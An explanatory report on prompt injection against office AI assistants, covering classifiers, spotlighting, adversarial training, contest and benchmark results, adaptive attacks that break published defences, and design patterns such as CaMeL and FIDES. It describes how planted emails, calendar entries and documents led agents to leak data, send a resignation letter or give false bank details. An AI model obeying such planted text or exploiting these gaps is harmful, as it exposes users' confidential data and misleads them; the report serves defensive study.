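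The test did not include an attacker who adapts to the filter. The researchers fixed the planted pages in advance, and the filter's training examples included all four types. Planted text that resembled an ordinary question was still hard to catch. With one ranking method, half of the pages in one such category got through. The collection also had no links, publication dates or site reputations, which a real search engine could use.

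Zhou and colleagues measured whether a planted page reached the model, not whether the model obeyed it. In a follow-up with two small models on 104 cases, they could not confirm any successful attacks, even without the filter. The 94 and 16 per cent figures therefore do not measure how many successful attacks the filter would prevent.

### Prompt Shields and the problem of false alarms

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier that checks outside text for planted instructions before the model answers. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When it flags a text, the product must block it or take another protective step. The EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks got past Copilot's protections with instructions worded as routine business.

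In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured how many attacks Prompt Shields misses. They ran a public contest in which people sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not requested. The researchers later ran Prompt Shields on 25,323 first-round emails that had made the assistant call its email tool. The original version flagged 60 per cent of them and an updated version flagged 68 per cent. Of the 3,688 such emails from the second round, the two versions flagged 43 and 49 per cent respectively.

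A classifier also flags some harmless emails, and these can far outnumber the attacks because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million emails, 100 of which contain planted instructions. Its classifier catches 60 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless emails:

```
attacks stopped:                      100 * 0.60      =    60
harmless emails blocked:          999,900 * 0.005     = 5,000
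harmless emails per attack stopped:     5,000 / 60    =    83
```

If only one email in a million were an attack, the company would block about 8,300 harmless emails for each attack it stopped. Better detection would not help much. A classifier that caught all 100 attacks in the first example would still block 50 harmless emails for each one. To block only one harmless email per attack stopped, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.006 per cent.

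For an employee who receives 100 emails a day, a 0.5 per cent false-positive rate means one false alarm every two days. If the product leaves flagged emails out of the context, they stay in the inbox but Copilot answers without them, and the employee may not realise that anything is missing.

A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent is hard to guarantee. Zhou and colleagues tuned their filter to that limit on one set of questions, but on new questions it wrongly rejected between 0.59 and 0.65 per cent of harmless pages. In the contest, Prompt Shields flagged none of 300 harmless emails invented by the organisers, but a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would have a 22 per cent chance of flagging none.

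### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of outside text so that the model can tell it apart from real instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, describe three versions. This is how each would present one sentence from an email:

```
original       Please reply by Friday.
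delimiting     << Please reply by Friday. >>
datamarking    Please^reply^by^Friday.
encoding       UGxlYXNlIHJlcGx5IGJ5IEZyaWRheS4=
```

Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts one between all the words, so every part of the text is marked. Encoding rewrites the text in Base64, which capable models can read. In each version, the maker explains the marking in its instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

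The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an order to reply with only a certain keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, it obeyed in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. A plain warning not to follow instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiting roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the rate was 8.0 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding.

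Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them badly because the model made mistakes in decoding, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against relying on delimiting alone because an attacker who learns the symbols can use them too. A product can make its marks harder to guess by choosing new ones for each request. A five-character mark drawn from a set of 20 characters has 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible forms.

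The low success rates come from an easy test. Every document contained a variation of one crude attack, and the researchers did not count an attack as successful if the model summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword. They do not claim that spotlighting makes a model secure. They compare spotlighting to early telephone networks, which carried voices and control signals on the same line at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the control tones and make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which current language models do not have.

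### Training the model to ignore planted orders

Developers can also train the model to treat outside text differently. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which the model learns to put its maker's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or tool result. StruQ, an academic method, keeps the request and the data in separate marked sections and trains the model on examples in which the data contain an order and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers, one to the user's request and one to the planted order, and trains it to prefer the first.

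Google trains Gemini on attacks that it has developed against Gemini. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe an automated system that keeps attacking past, current and future versions of the model. The simulated attacker knows neither the private data *d* nor the exact words of the user's request *u*, and looks for a text *x* that works as often as possible across many combinations:

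```
best x = the text with the highest average, over (u, d), of success(u, d, x)
```

An attack scores 1 if Gemini sends out the private data and 0 otherwise. This measure suits a mass-market product because it favours texts that an attacker could send unchanged to many users.

Shi and colleagues report that training on such attacks made Gemini harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its other abilities. The small open models that Zverev and colleagues trained to separate instructions from data lost more than a quarter of their utility on average. Google's experience suggests that a developer with enough resources can avoid that loss. But Shi and colleagues do not consider training alone sufficient, because nobody can list every attack in advance. Like Greshake and colleagues, they found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

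### Scores for recent models

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, a summary of the April 2026 card, and those for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Task | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
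|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
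| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Writing code | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The coding tests were not all the same, so Opus 4.6's perfect score does not mean that it is safer than the later models.

Models have quickly become better at resisting planted instructions. In tests of web browsing, attackers breached Opus 4.6 in 119 of 148 environments. They breached Mythos Preview in one, and in none when its safeguards were on. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

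These results do not rule out rare failures. Even if the 148 environments had been a random sample of real attacks, finding no breaches would be consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 2 per cent. Real attackers also choose whatever works best, so their attacks will not resemble a random sample.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found a low failure rate when attackers typed their instructions into the chat and a higher one when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rate is the relevant one for office assistants, because planted text reaches them that way.

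### Why the two-hundredth attempt matters

An attacker who fails once can reword the text and try again, so a success rate for one attempt can make a product look much safer than it is. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^n

p = 17.8%,  n = 200:    practically 100%
p = 0.43%,  n = 200:    58%
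```

Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. The rate would have been close to 100 per cent if the attempts had been independent, but in some test scenarios all 200 failed, while in others an early one succeeded. The 58 per cent estimate for Mythos Preview is therefore probably too high, though its single-attempt rate of 0.43 per cent is not enough to work out by how much. Attackers can practise on their own accounts first, so a company choosing an assistant needs to know the success rate after many attempts, on tasks like the ones its staff will give it.

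### A contest with 839 attackers

The LLMail-Inject contest tested defences against people who could adapt their attacks. Across two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, 370,724 of them in the first round. The organisers told participants which defences were in place, gave feedback on each attempt and offered prizes. To win a level, an email had to get into the assistant's context, avoid detection and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

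Participants faced four defences, which were Prompt Shields, spotlighting, TaskTracker and an LLM judge. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after the model reads the email, and raises an alarm if the model seems to have changed task. For the LLM judge, the organisers asked a language model whether the email contained an injection. The last column of the table covers the level in which teams had to steal a profit forecast from an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini.

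| Defence | First-round attacks caught when replayed | Average attempts before a team's first success | Teams that beat it on the data-theft level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.4% | 89 | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Does not detect attacks | Not reported | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 159 | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 506 | 31.8% |
| All defences together | Not reported | Not reported | 16.6% |

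The judge detected 99.4 per cent of the replayed attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that attempted the level beat it. The replayed emails included every failed experiment that had made the assistant call the tool, but a team needed only one email that worked. The judge also costs much more to run than a simple classifier.

Fewer than 1 per cent of first-round submissions succeeded at every step. Avoiding detection seems to have made the emails less effective. The assistant called its email tool for about 19 per cent of the emails that a defence flagged and only 4 per cent of those that got through. Emails with clear orders were more likely to influence the model but easier to detect.

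Abdelnabi and colleagues later tested the contest emails on models that had not been in the contest. GPT-4o followed the planted instructions in 58 per cent of the emails, GPT-5 mini in 47 per cent and GPT-5 in about 23 per cent, although GPT-5 had failed on at most 0.2 per cent of attacks in earlier benchmarks for agents. Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist injection, followed them in 32 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent on existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain a few hundred attacks built from fixed templates, while many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

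The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest's most successful strategies. Without any refinement, 18 per cent worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2 per cent on GPT-5.2. Newer models are harder to fool, but these figures don't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve by refining the attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The most damaging results for probabilistic defences come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose fourteen researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using programs that repeatedly revised a text according to how well it had worked, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded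 more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

Spotlighting let through as few as 1 per cent of the standard attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Three classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, each failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent. The researchers did not test Prompt Shields. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a stricter classifier would also have blocked many more harmless texts.

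On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together beat every task. A company that tests its product only with automated attacks may therefore miss flaws that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attack programs generous conditions: large amounts of computing power and, in the classifier tests, the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. They studied published defences in test environments, not complete products such as Copilot. They examined whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, but did not measure how much effort it would take to break. Their results show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of security, but not that the defences are useless.

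### What layers add

Defenders reply that no single layer has to stop everything, because each one means an attack takes more effort. Shi and colleagues say most defences for AI models work this way, making manipulation harder but not impossible. Nasr and colleagues agree that classifiers are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

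The contest supports this argument. Teams that beat the judge needed almost six times as many attempts as teams that beat Prompt Shields. On the data-theft level, 32 to 60 per cent of teams beat each defence by itself, but only 17 per cent beat all the defences combined. In the second round, with improved defences, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. But the organisers changed several things at once, so they cannot say which change made the difference.

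Layers add less protection when they miss the same attacks. Prompt Shields missed 39.6 per cent of the replayed emails and TaskTracker missed 23.9 per cent. 11.0 per cent got past both, slightly more than the 9.5 per cent (0.396 * 0.239) expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Combining Prompt Shields and two versions of TaskTracker with the judge caught 99.8 per cent. But adding checks can also increase false alarms, because a harmless email has to pass all of them.

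Nasr and colleagues still got past combinations of classifiers. Their attackers had more computing power and more detailed feedback than the contest's participants, which may explain the different results. A program can easily make five hundred attempts, though writing that many emails by hand would be a lot of work. The contest also had no penalty for failure. A company could make practice harder by suspending accounts after repeated suspicious attempts, though an attacker could open new accounts.

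Combining filters, marking and training is therefore worthwhile, because they stop crude attacks and slow down skilled attackers, but they cannot be the only protection for a company's files against instructions planted in a stranger's email. Microsoft takes the same view and tries to design its products so that an injection does no harm even when the model follows it.

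## How far can permissions, approvals and product design limit the damage?

Microsoft aims to make successful injections harmless. It compares this to the protections in operating systems that stop attackers from exploiting many memory errors, even though programmers keep making such errors. A company can limit what the assistant reads, or the product can require the user's approval before the assistant acts. The maker can also design the assistant so that outside text cannot influence which actions it takes.

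### Everything the employee can open

Copilot works with its user's permissions, so it cannot give an attacker a file that the user is not allowed to open. This protection helps less when a company shares files with more people than need them, a problem administrators call oversharing. Suppose someone in human resources once shared a folder of salary letters with the whole company instead of the five people who needed it. This did little harm while nobody else knew where the folder was, but an assistant that searches everything its user can open may find the letters when an employee asks about pay, or when a planted email tells it to look.

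Correcting the folder's permissions rules out that leak for everyone except the five people who need the salary letters for their work, whatever the model does. An attacker who reaches one of those five people's assistants can still get the letters. Microsoft's guidance for developers therefore recommends giving an agent only the privileges it needs for a task and removing them after each use. An assistant moving a meeting would then have no access to salary letters, even if its user does.

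A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" marks a file or email and can restrict what people with access do with it. In Purview, Microsoft's system for managing company data, an administrator can add a data-loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from summarising files with a certain label, even for people who may open them. The label alone does not do this, and Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be marked Highly Confidential without such a rule in place.

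Such a rule may still reveal that a document exists. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot said it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. If the project were a secret takeover, confirming that it exists might already reveal too much. According to Bertram, information can also still leak through citations, titles and files that users upload with their questions.

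Rules based on labels also miss anything unlabelled. Microsoft plans a further control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Copilot Cowork's answers if Purview has classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date.

### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

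In early 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, without any attacker and despite company rules against it. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the problem was first spotted on 21 January. The error affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those folders, including the incoming messages.

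Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. By 20 February it had reached most of the affected customers, according to TechInformed. TechInformed also reports that the public incident notices omitted both the number of customers affected and the date the error first appeared.

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This addresses the worry that colleagues could read each other's mail, but not the risk of prompt injection. An employee might have drafted a confidential email about a takeover, then asked Copilot a question that also brought in a stranger's message. The rule would normally have kept the draft out of the context, but while the rule was broken, text planted in the message could have directed the model to use the draft. Nobody has reported such a theft, but a deterministic defence guarantees protection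 only while its code works.

### What a stolen account gains from Copilot

Permissions offer little protection against an intruder who has logged in as the employee. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed how such an intruder could use Copilot. His tool, LOLCopilot, went through the victim's emails, drafted new ones in the same style and sent them to the victim's contacts. According to Futurism, Bargury said a hacker would normally spend days on one convincing email, whereas the tool could produce hundreds in minutes.

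Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* rightly stresses that the intruder must first take over an account. Even without Copilot, someone with the password could read the mailbox and send messages from it. Copilot makes the attack faster, because it can work out whom the victim writes to, what they are discussing and how the victim would phrase the next message.

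Zenity's slides for the talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, also list bypassing data-loss rules among the things a stolen account made possible. According to the slides, companies don't label everything, and Teams messages never have labels. They also record that the stolen-account method gave no initial way into the company and did not get Copilot to send data outside. Bargury then turned to planted text for both.

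Files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label among their sources since 1 July 2026, according to Kusenberg (2026) in *Copilot Created the Document*. Copilot in Word had done this since early 2024. If an intruder asks for a report on a secret acquisition, the new file should have the same label as the documents behind it, and any rule against sending such files out of the company can apply. The intruder can still read the report on the screen, and a file inherits no label from unlabelled sources.

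### When approval helps

Copilot can draft a reply in Outlook, but the employee has to send it. An intruder using the employee's account can also press Send, so this step protects the company only when the employee is the one using the account.

User approval works best for actions that are easy to check and that the user has just requested. Someone who asked for a reply to a supplier expects to read it and would probably notice a strange recipient. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes checking the draft as a fairly small burden on a desktop computer but a much larger one when the assistant reads the message aloud. The paper also advises against skipping approval for emails to colleagues. These emails keep data inside the company, but planted text could still make the assistant ask a colleague to ignore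 a security alert.

Even a careful reader can miss some attacks. A draft may contain stolen data encoded in invisible characters. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant asks for approval before running each computer command, but most users could not tell a harmless command from a harmful one.

People may also stop reading approval requests. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call this confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Neither group measured how often this happens with office assistants, so the warning rests on argument, but the argument is a good one. In a hypothetical case where an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, an employee would see a malicious request about every 500 working days and would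 by then be approving requests out of habit.

The Gemini calendar attacks used ordinary replies such as "thanks" as triggers, so a product should ask for approval with a separate button, shown next to the message's exact recipient and text. The product's own code should fill in those details, since planted text could influence a description that the model writes.

If a product asked for approval less often, people would have more attention for each request. It could ask only when a stranger's text has influenced an action, but it would then have to track where text came from.

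### One email, three designs

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email and reply to it. The email contains hidden instructions to find the department's budget and send it to another address. An ordinary assistant decides what to do after reading the email, so the hidden instructions can make it search for the budget and send a second message.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that restrict an assistant once it has read untrusted text. In the one called plan-then-execute, the model commits to its actions before it sees the email:

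```
1. read this email
2. summarise it for the user
3. draft a reply
4. send the draft to the sender
```

The product blocks any search for the budget or message to another address, because neither action is in the plan. The hidden text can still change the wording of the summary and the reply. If the plan has more steps, the hidden text can influence those too. For example, if the assistant must look up the answer to a supplier's question, the hidden text may change what the assistant searches for and put the result in the reply.

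The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and drafts the reply. A privileged model operates the tools but is never given the email. It refers to the draft by a placeholder such as REPLY, and ordinary software inserts the text when the message is sent.

Other patterns suit narrower jobs, such as finding invoices in a folder. The assistant can give each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the assistant treats the other files.

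CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the dual LLM idea further. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program:

```
email   = read_email(current)
summary = quarantined_model("summarise", email)
reply   = quarantined_model("draft a reply", email)
send_email(to = email.sender, body = reply)
show(summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the call against the company's policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks an email if its content comes from private data that the recipient isn't allowed to read.

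FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Every piece of data has a label for trust and a label for secrecy. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read the result:

```
readers(reply) = readers(email)         and  readers(budget)
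               = {employee, supplier}   and  {employee, finance}
               = {employee}
```

The table follows these labels through the task. It assumes that the supplier has asked about the price the department can pay.

| Data | Trust | Who may read it | May the assistant send it to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Employee, supplier | Yes |
| Reply based only on the email | Untrusted | Employee, supplier | Yes |
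| Budget file | Trusted | Employee, finance | No |
| Reply that uses the budget | Untrusted | Employee | No |

FIDES blocks the last message even if the hidden text has caused the quarantined model to include the budget. It also blocks any message whose recipient comes from the body of the email, because untrusted text would then determine where the data goes. The sender's address can count as trusted if the mail server has verified it.

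FIDES stores the email's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner read the email directly, all its later decisions would be untrusted and the labels would be useless. When a decision depends on the content, such as whether the email contains a meeting request, the planner can have a quarantined model read the text and return only yes or no, which is too short to carry an attacker's instruction.

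The company still has to decide how strict to make the rules. Under the strictest version, everything in an outgoing email must be trusted, so the assistant can never send a reply based on a stranger's message. The version in the table allows untrusted text in the body but doesn't let it influence the choice of recipient.

### The price in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat programs, and adds planted instructions to test security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue from ten case studies and give no AgentDojo scores for their patterns, so the table covers only the other two schemes and a later system, SecureClaw. The task figures in the first three rows combine the published results for the four programs, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

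| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without checks, GPT-4o | 152 | 82% |
| Basic agent with label checks, GPT-4o | 0 | 41% |
| FIDES with label checks, GPT-4o | 0 | 52% |
| CaMeL, rerun by SecureClaw's developers | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| SecureClaw | A small share of 629 | 61% |

Adding label checks to a basic agent stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss by hiding untrusted text from the planner. Three attacks on FIDES counted as successful under the benchmark's scoring, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none had both achieved the attacker's goal and broken the rules.

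CaMeL's result is harder to interpret. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents, but in *SecureClaw* (2026) it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The developers of a competing system ran that test and had to adapt CaMeL to their setup. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its score on the banking tasks. A company that wants these checks to enforce secrecy rules, as well as the fixed program, should expect performance closer to the lower figure.

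These defences reduce task success less as models improve. With FIDES, GPT-4o completed 41 per cent of the travel tasks, while o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, completed 68 per cent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policy checks on a set of industrial tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

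Those strong models also resist the benchmark's attacks without CaMeL. In the researchers' version of AgentDojo, planted text worked on GPT-4.1 in 36.1 per cent of cases, on Fable 5 in 1.5 per cent and on GPT-5.5 in none. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and attackers who adapt have broken defences that looked nearly perfect in such tests. CaMeL still helps against these attackers because the privileged model writes its program without seeing an email's text, so rewording the email does not change the program.

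AgentDojo also includes tasks that no assistant could complete during an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the payment details. Scores for usefulness during an attack are therefore less reliable than the table's figures for ordinary tasks.

### Gaps between the checked parts

A guarantee applies only to the parts of a product that the checks cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages.

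```
database * --> database agent --> coordinator --> messaging agent --> colleague

|

v

outside address **

 *   a stranger's text can enter here
 **  data can leave here
```

The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so text planted in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider as well. Gemini's calendar agent had a similar weakness, because it passed a planted title to the central model.

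The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Attacks succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases on average when each agent was protected on its own, and in none with multi-CaMeL. It reduced usefulness on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL's tracking. A program might change a public value only when a bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret if the program changes it, but an unchanged value still counts as public, even though it reveals that the balance is high. The code around the interpreter can also leak information, because it retries after a policy blocks a run. Each block or success can reveal one bit, and enough repetitions could reveal the whole secret. An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's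 text.

Their own system, LLMbda, comes with computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. FIDES deliberately doesn't track what an outsider could infer from the order in which the assistant calls its tools, since blocking that leak too would rule out most useful work.

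### False summaries and open-ended requests

None of these designs guarantees that a summary is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that contains an instruction to the quarantined model to return an empty summary. If the model obeys, the user gets an empty summary even though the assistant takes only permitted steps and no secret leaves the company.

A false answer can do more harm than an empty one. In the second part of his talk, Bargury sent an employee an email that caused Copilot to give her the wrong bank details for a payment, even if she did not open it. A data-flow rule would not block this attack, because the employee is allowed to read email addressed to her and would make the payment herself. The product could at least show her the trust label, so she knows the account number came from an outside message. According to Zenity's slides, Copilot in 2024 did not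 distinguish between a colleague and an outsider using the colleague's name in Teams.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the reply is also a risk, because a quarantined model may plant new instructions in it that could affect the recipient's assistant.

Other requests work only if outside text determines the next step. An assistant told to "deal with the requests in my inbox", for example, cannot know what to do until it has read the emails. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right actions depend on the data. The share is 5 per cent for the office tasks but over 40 per cent for banking and chat. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what FIDES is supposed to prevent.

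A yes-or-no question helps when the designers know the possible actions in advance. But the attacker may still influence the answer and so choose between actions the plan already allows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to prepare for many situations it could not see, and an average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The protected assistant kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the leading models. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could still get the assistant to click through to the attacker's site, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan.

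Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building assistants for limited jobs. That advice fits a tool that sorts invoices much better than it fits Copilot or Gemini, which Microsoft and Google sell for almost any office task. A developer could still apply a strict design to the riskiest actions, such as sending email outside the company, and give the assistant more freedom in its other actions.

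Microsoft recommends information-flow control to developers and describes FIDES as part of the foundation for its next generation of defences. This is a plan for future products and does not show that Copilot already uses information-flow control.

### What an administrator can restrict today

Customers cannot redesign the assistant, but they can limit what a successful injection would reach. Microsoft's advice for Microsoft 365 starts with permissions, sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention rules. Correcting overshared folders should come first, because it also protects files that nobody has labelled. Bertram suggests testing a data-loss prevention rule by asking Copilot the same question about a protected file before and after the rule takes effect. An administrator who repeated that test regularly might also have noticed the fault with confidential emails, if the test included the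 Sent Items and Drafts folders.

The Microsoft setting that labels outside senders should also be on, because Microsoft's fix for the Outlook flaws that Måløy found depends on it. Another setting reportedly keeps outside messages out of Copilot's answers, which suits a team that deals mainly with colleagues better than a purchasing department. Companies can also withhold tools that an agent doesn't need, such as the ability to send email if it only prepares reports.

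The calendar is an obvious place to start in Google Workspace because published attacks have used it. Refusing invitations from strangers would block the calendar route that Nassi and colleagues used, and hiding event details from outsiders would block Miggo's. Gemini could still answer questions about the user's own meetings, but attackers could also reach it by planting text in an ordinary email.

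## Were these assistants released too soon, and who should bear the risk?

Companies released these assistants before anyone had a reliable defence against planted instructions, and even strict limits on tools and data leave gaps. Critics and makers largely agree on this, but they disagree about whether the companies should have waited and who should bear the losses when an attack succeeds.

### The case for waiting

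In March 2023 Kai Greshake argued in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that companies could not safely deploy the language models of the time. Few people depended on them yet, and he wanted a robust defence in place before companies built them into everything.

Greshake doubted that a filter could be that defence. He argued from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will do something malicious. He reasoned that planted text works like a program that the model runs, so no filter can classify every text correctly without determining what the model would do with it. For example, an attacker could encrypt the instructions with a key that is available to the model but not to the filter.

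Programmers find plenty of errors in practice despite the theorem, because the programs people write are a small part of all possible programs. Greshake replied to this objection that an attacker will choose the cases a filter handles badly. Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which real models lack, so it proves less than he suggests. But his point about attackers has held up. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

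Greshake objected to deploying the models of 2023 because doing so would endanger all the data people entrusted to them, though he did not dismiss the technology itself. Newer models are much better at resisting text planted by attackers, but nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose assistant will ignore it.

### Living with a flaw that may never go away

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Atlas is a browser whose agent can click and type on websites for the user. Soon after its launch in October 2025, researchers manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc, according to Fortune (2025).

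OpenAI concluded that it should keep the product available and find flaws before criminals do. It trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker drafts a text to plant, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the text several times. In one case it planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

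OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant model, which it gave to all Atlas users in December. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because they cannot see the agent's private reasoning. But it published no attack success rates from before and after the update, and people had already been using the weaker version for about two months.

The Decoder objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its agent. OpenAI's safety advice partly supports this criticism. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible, checking each confirmation request, and avoiding broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This is sensible, but much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle broad requests.

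Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem, but it sets stricter conditions for deployment. David C wants organisations to treat injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer.

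Under that rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't search for salary letters, because the stranger couldn't either, so EchoLeak would have failed. But the assistant also couldn't compare a supplier's emailed quote with the department's budget, which is the kind of task companies buy an office assistant to do.

Microsoft likewise regards injection as an inherent risk and manages it with layers of defence. It says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class.

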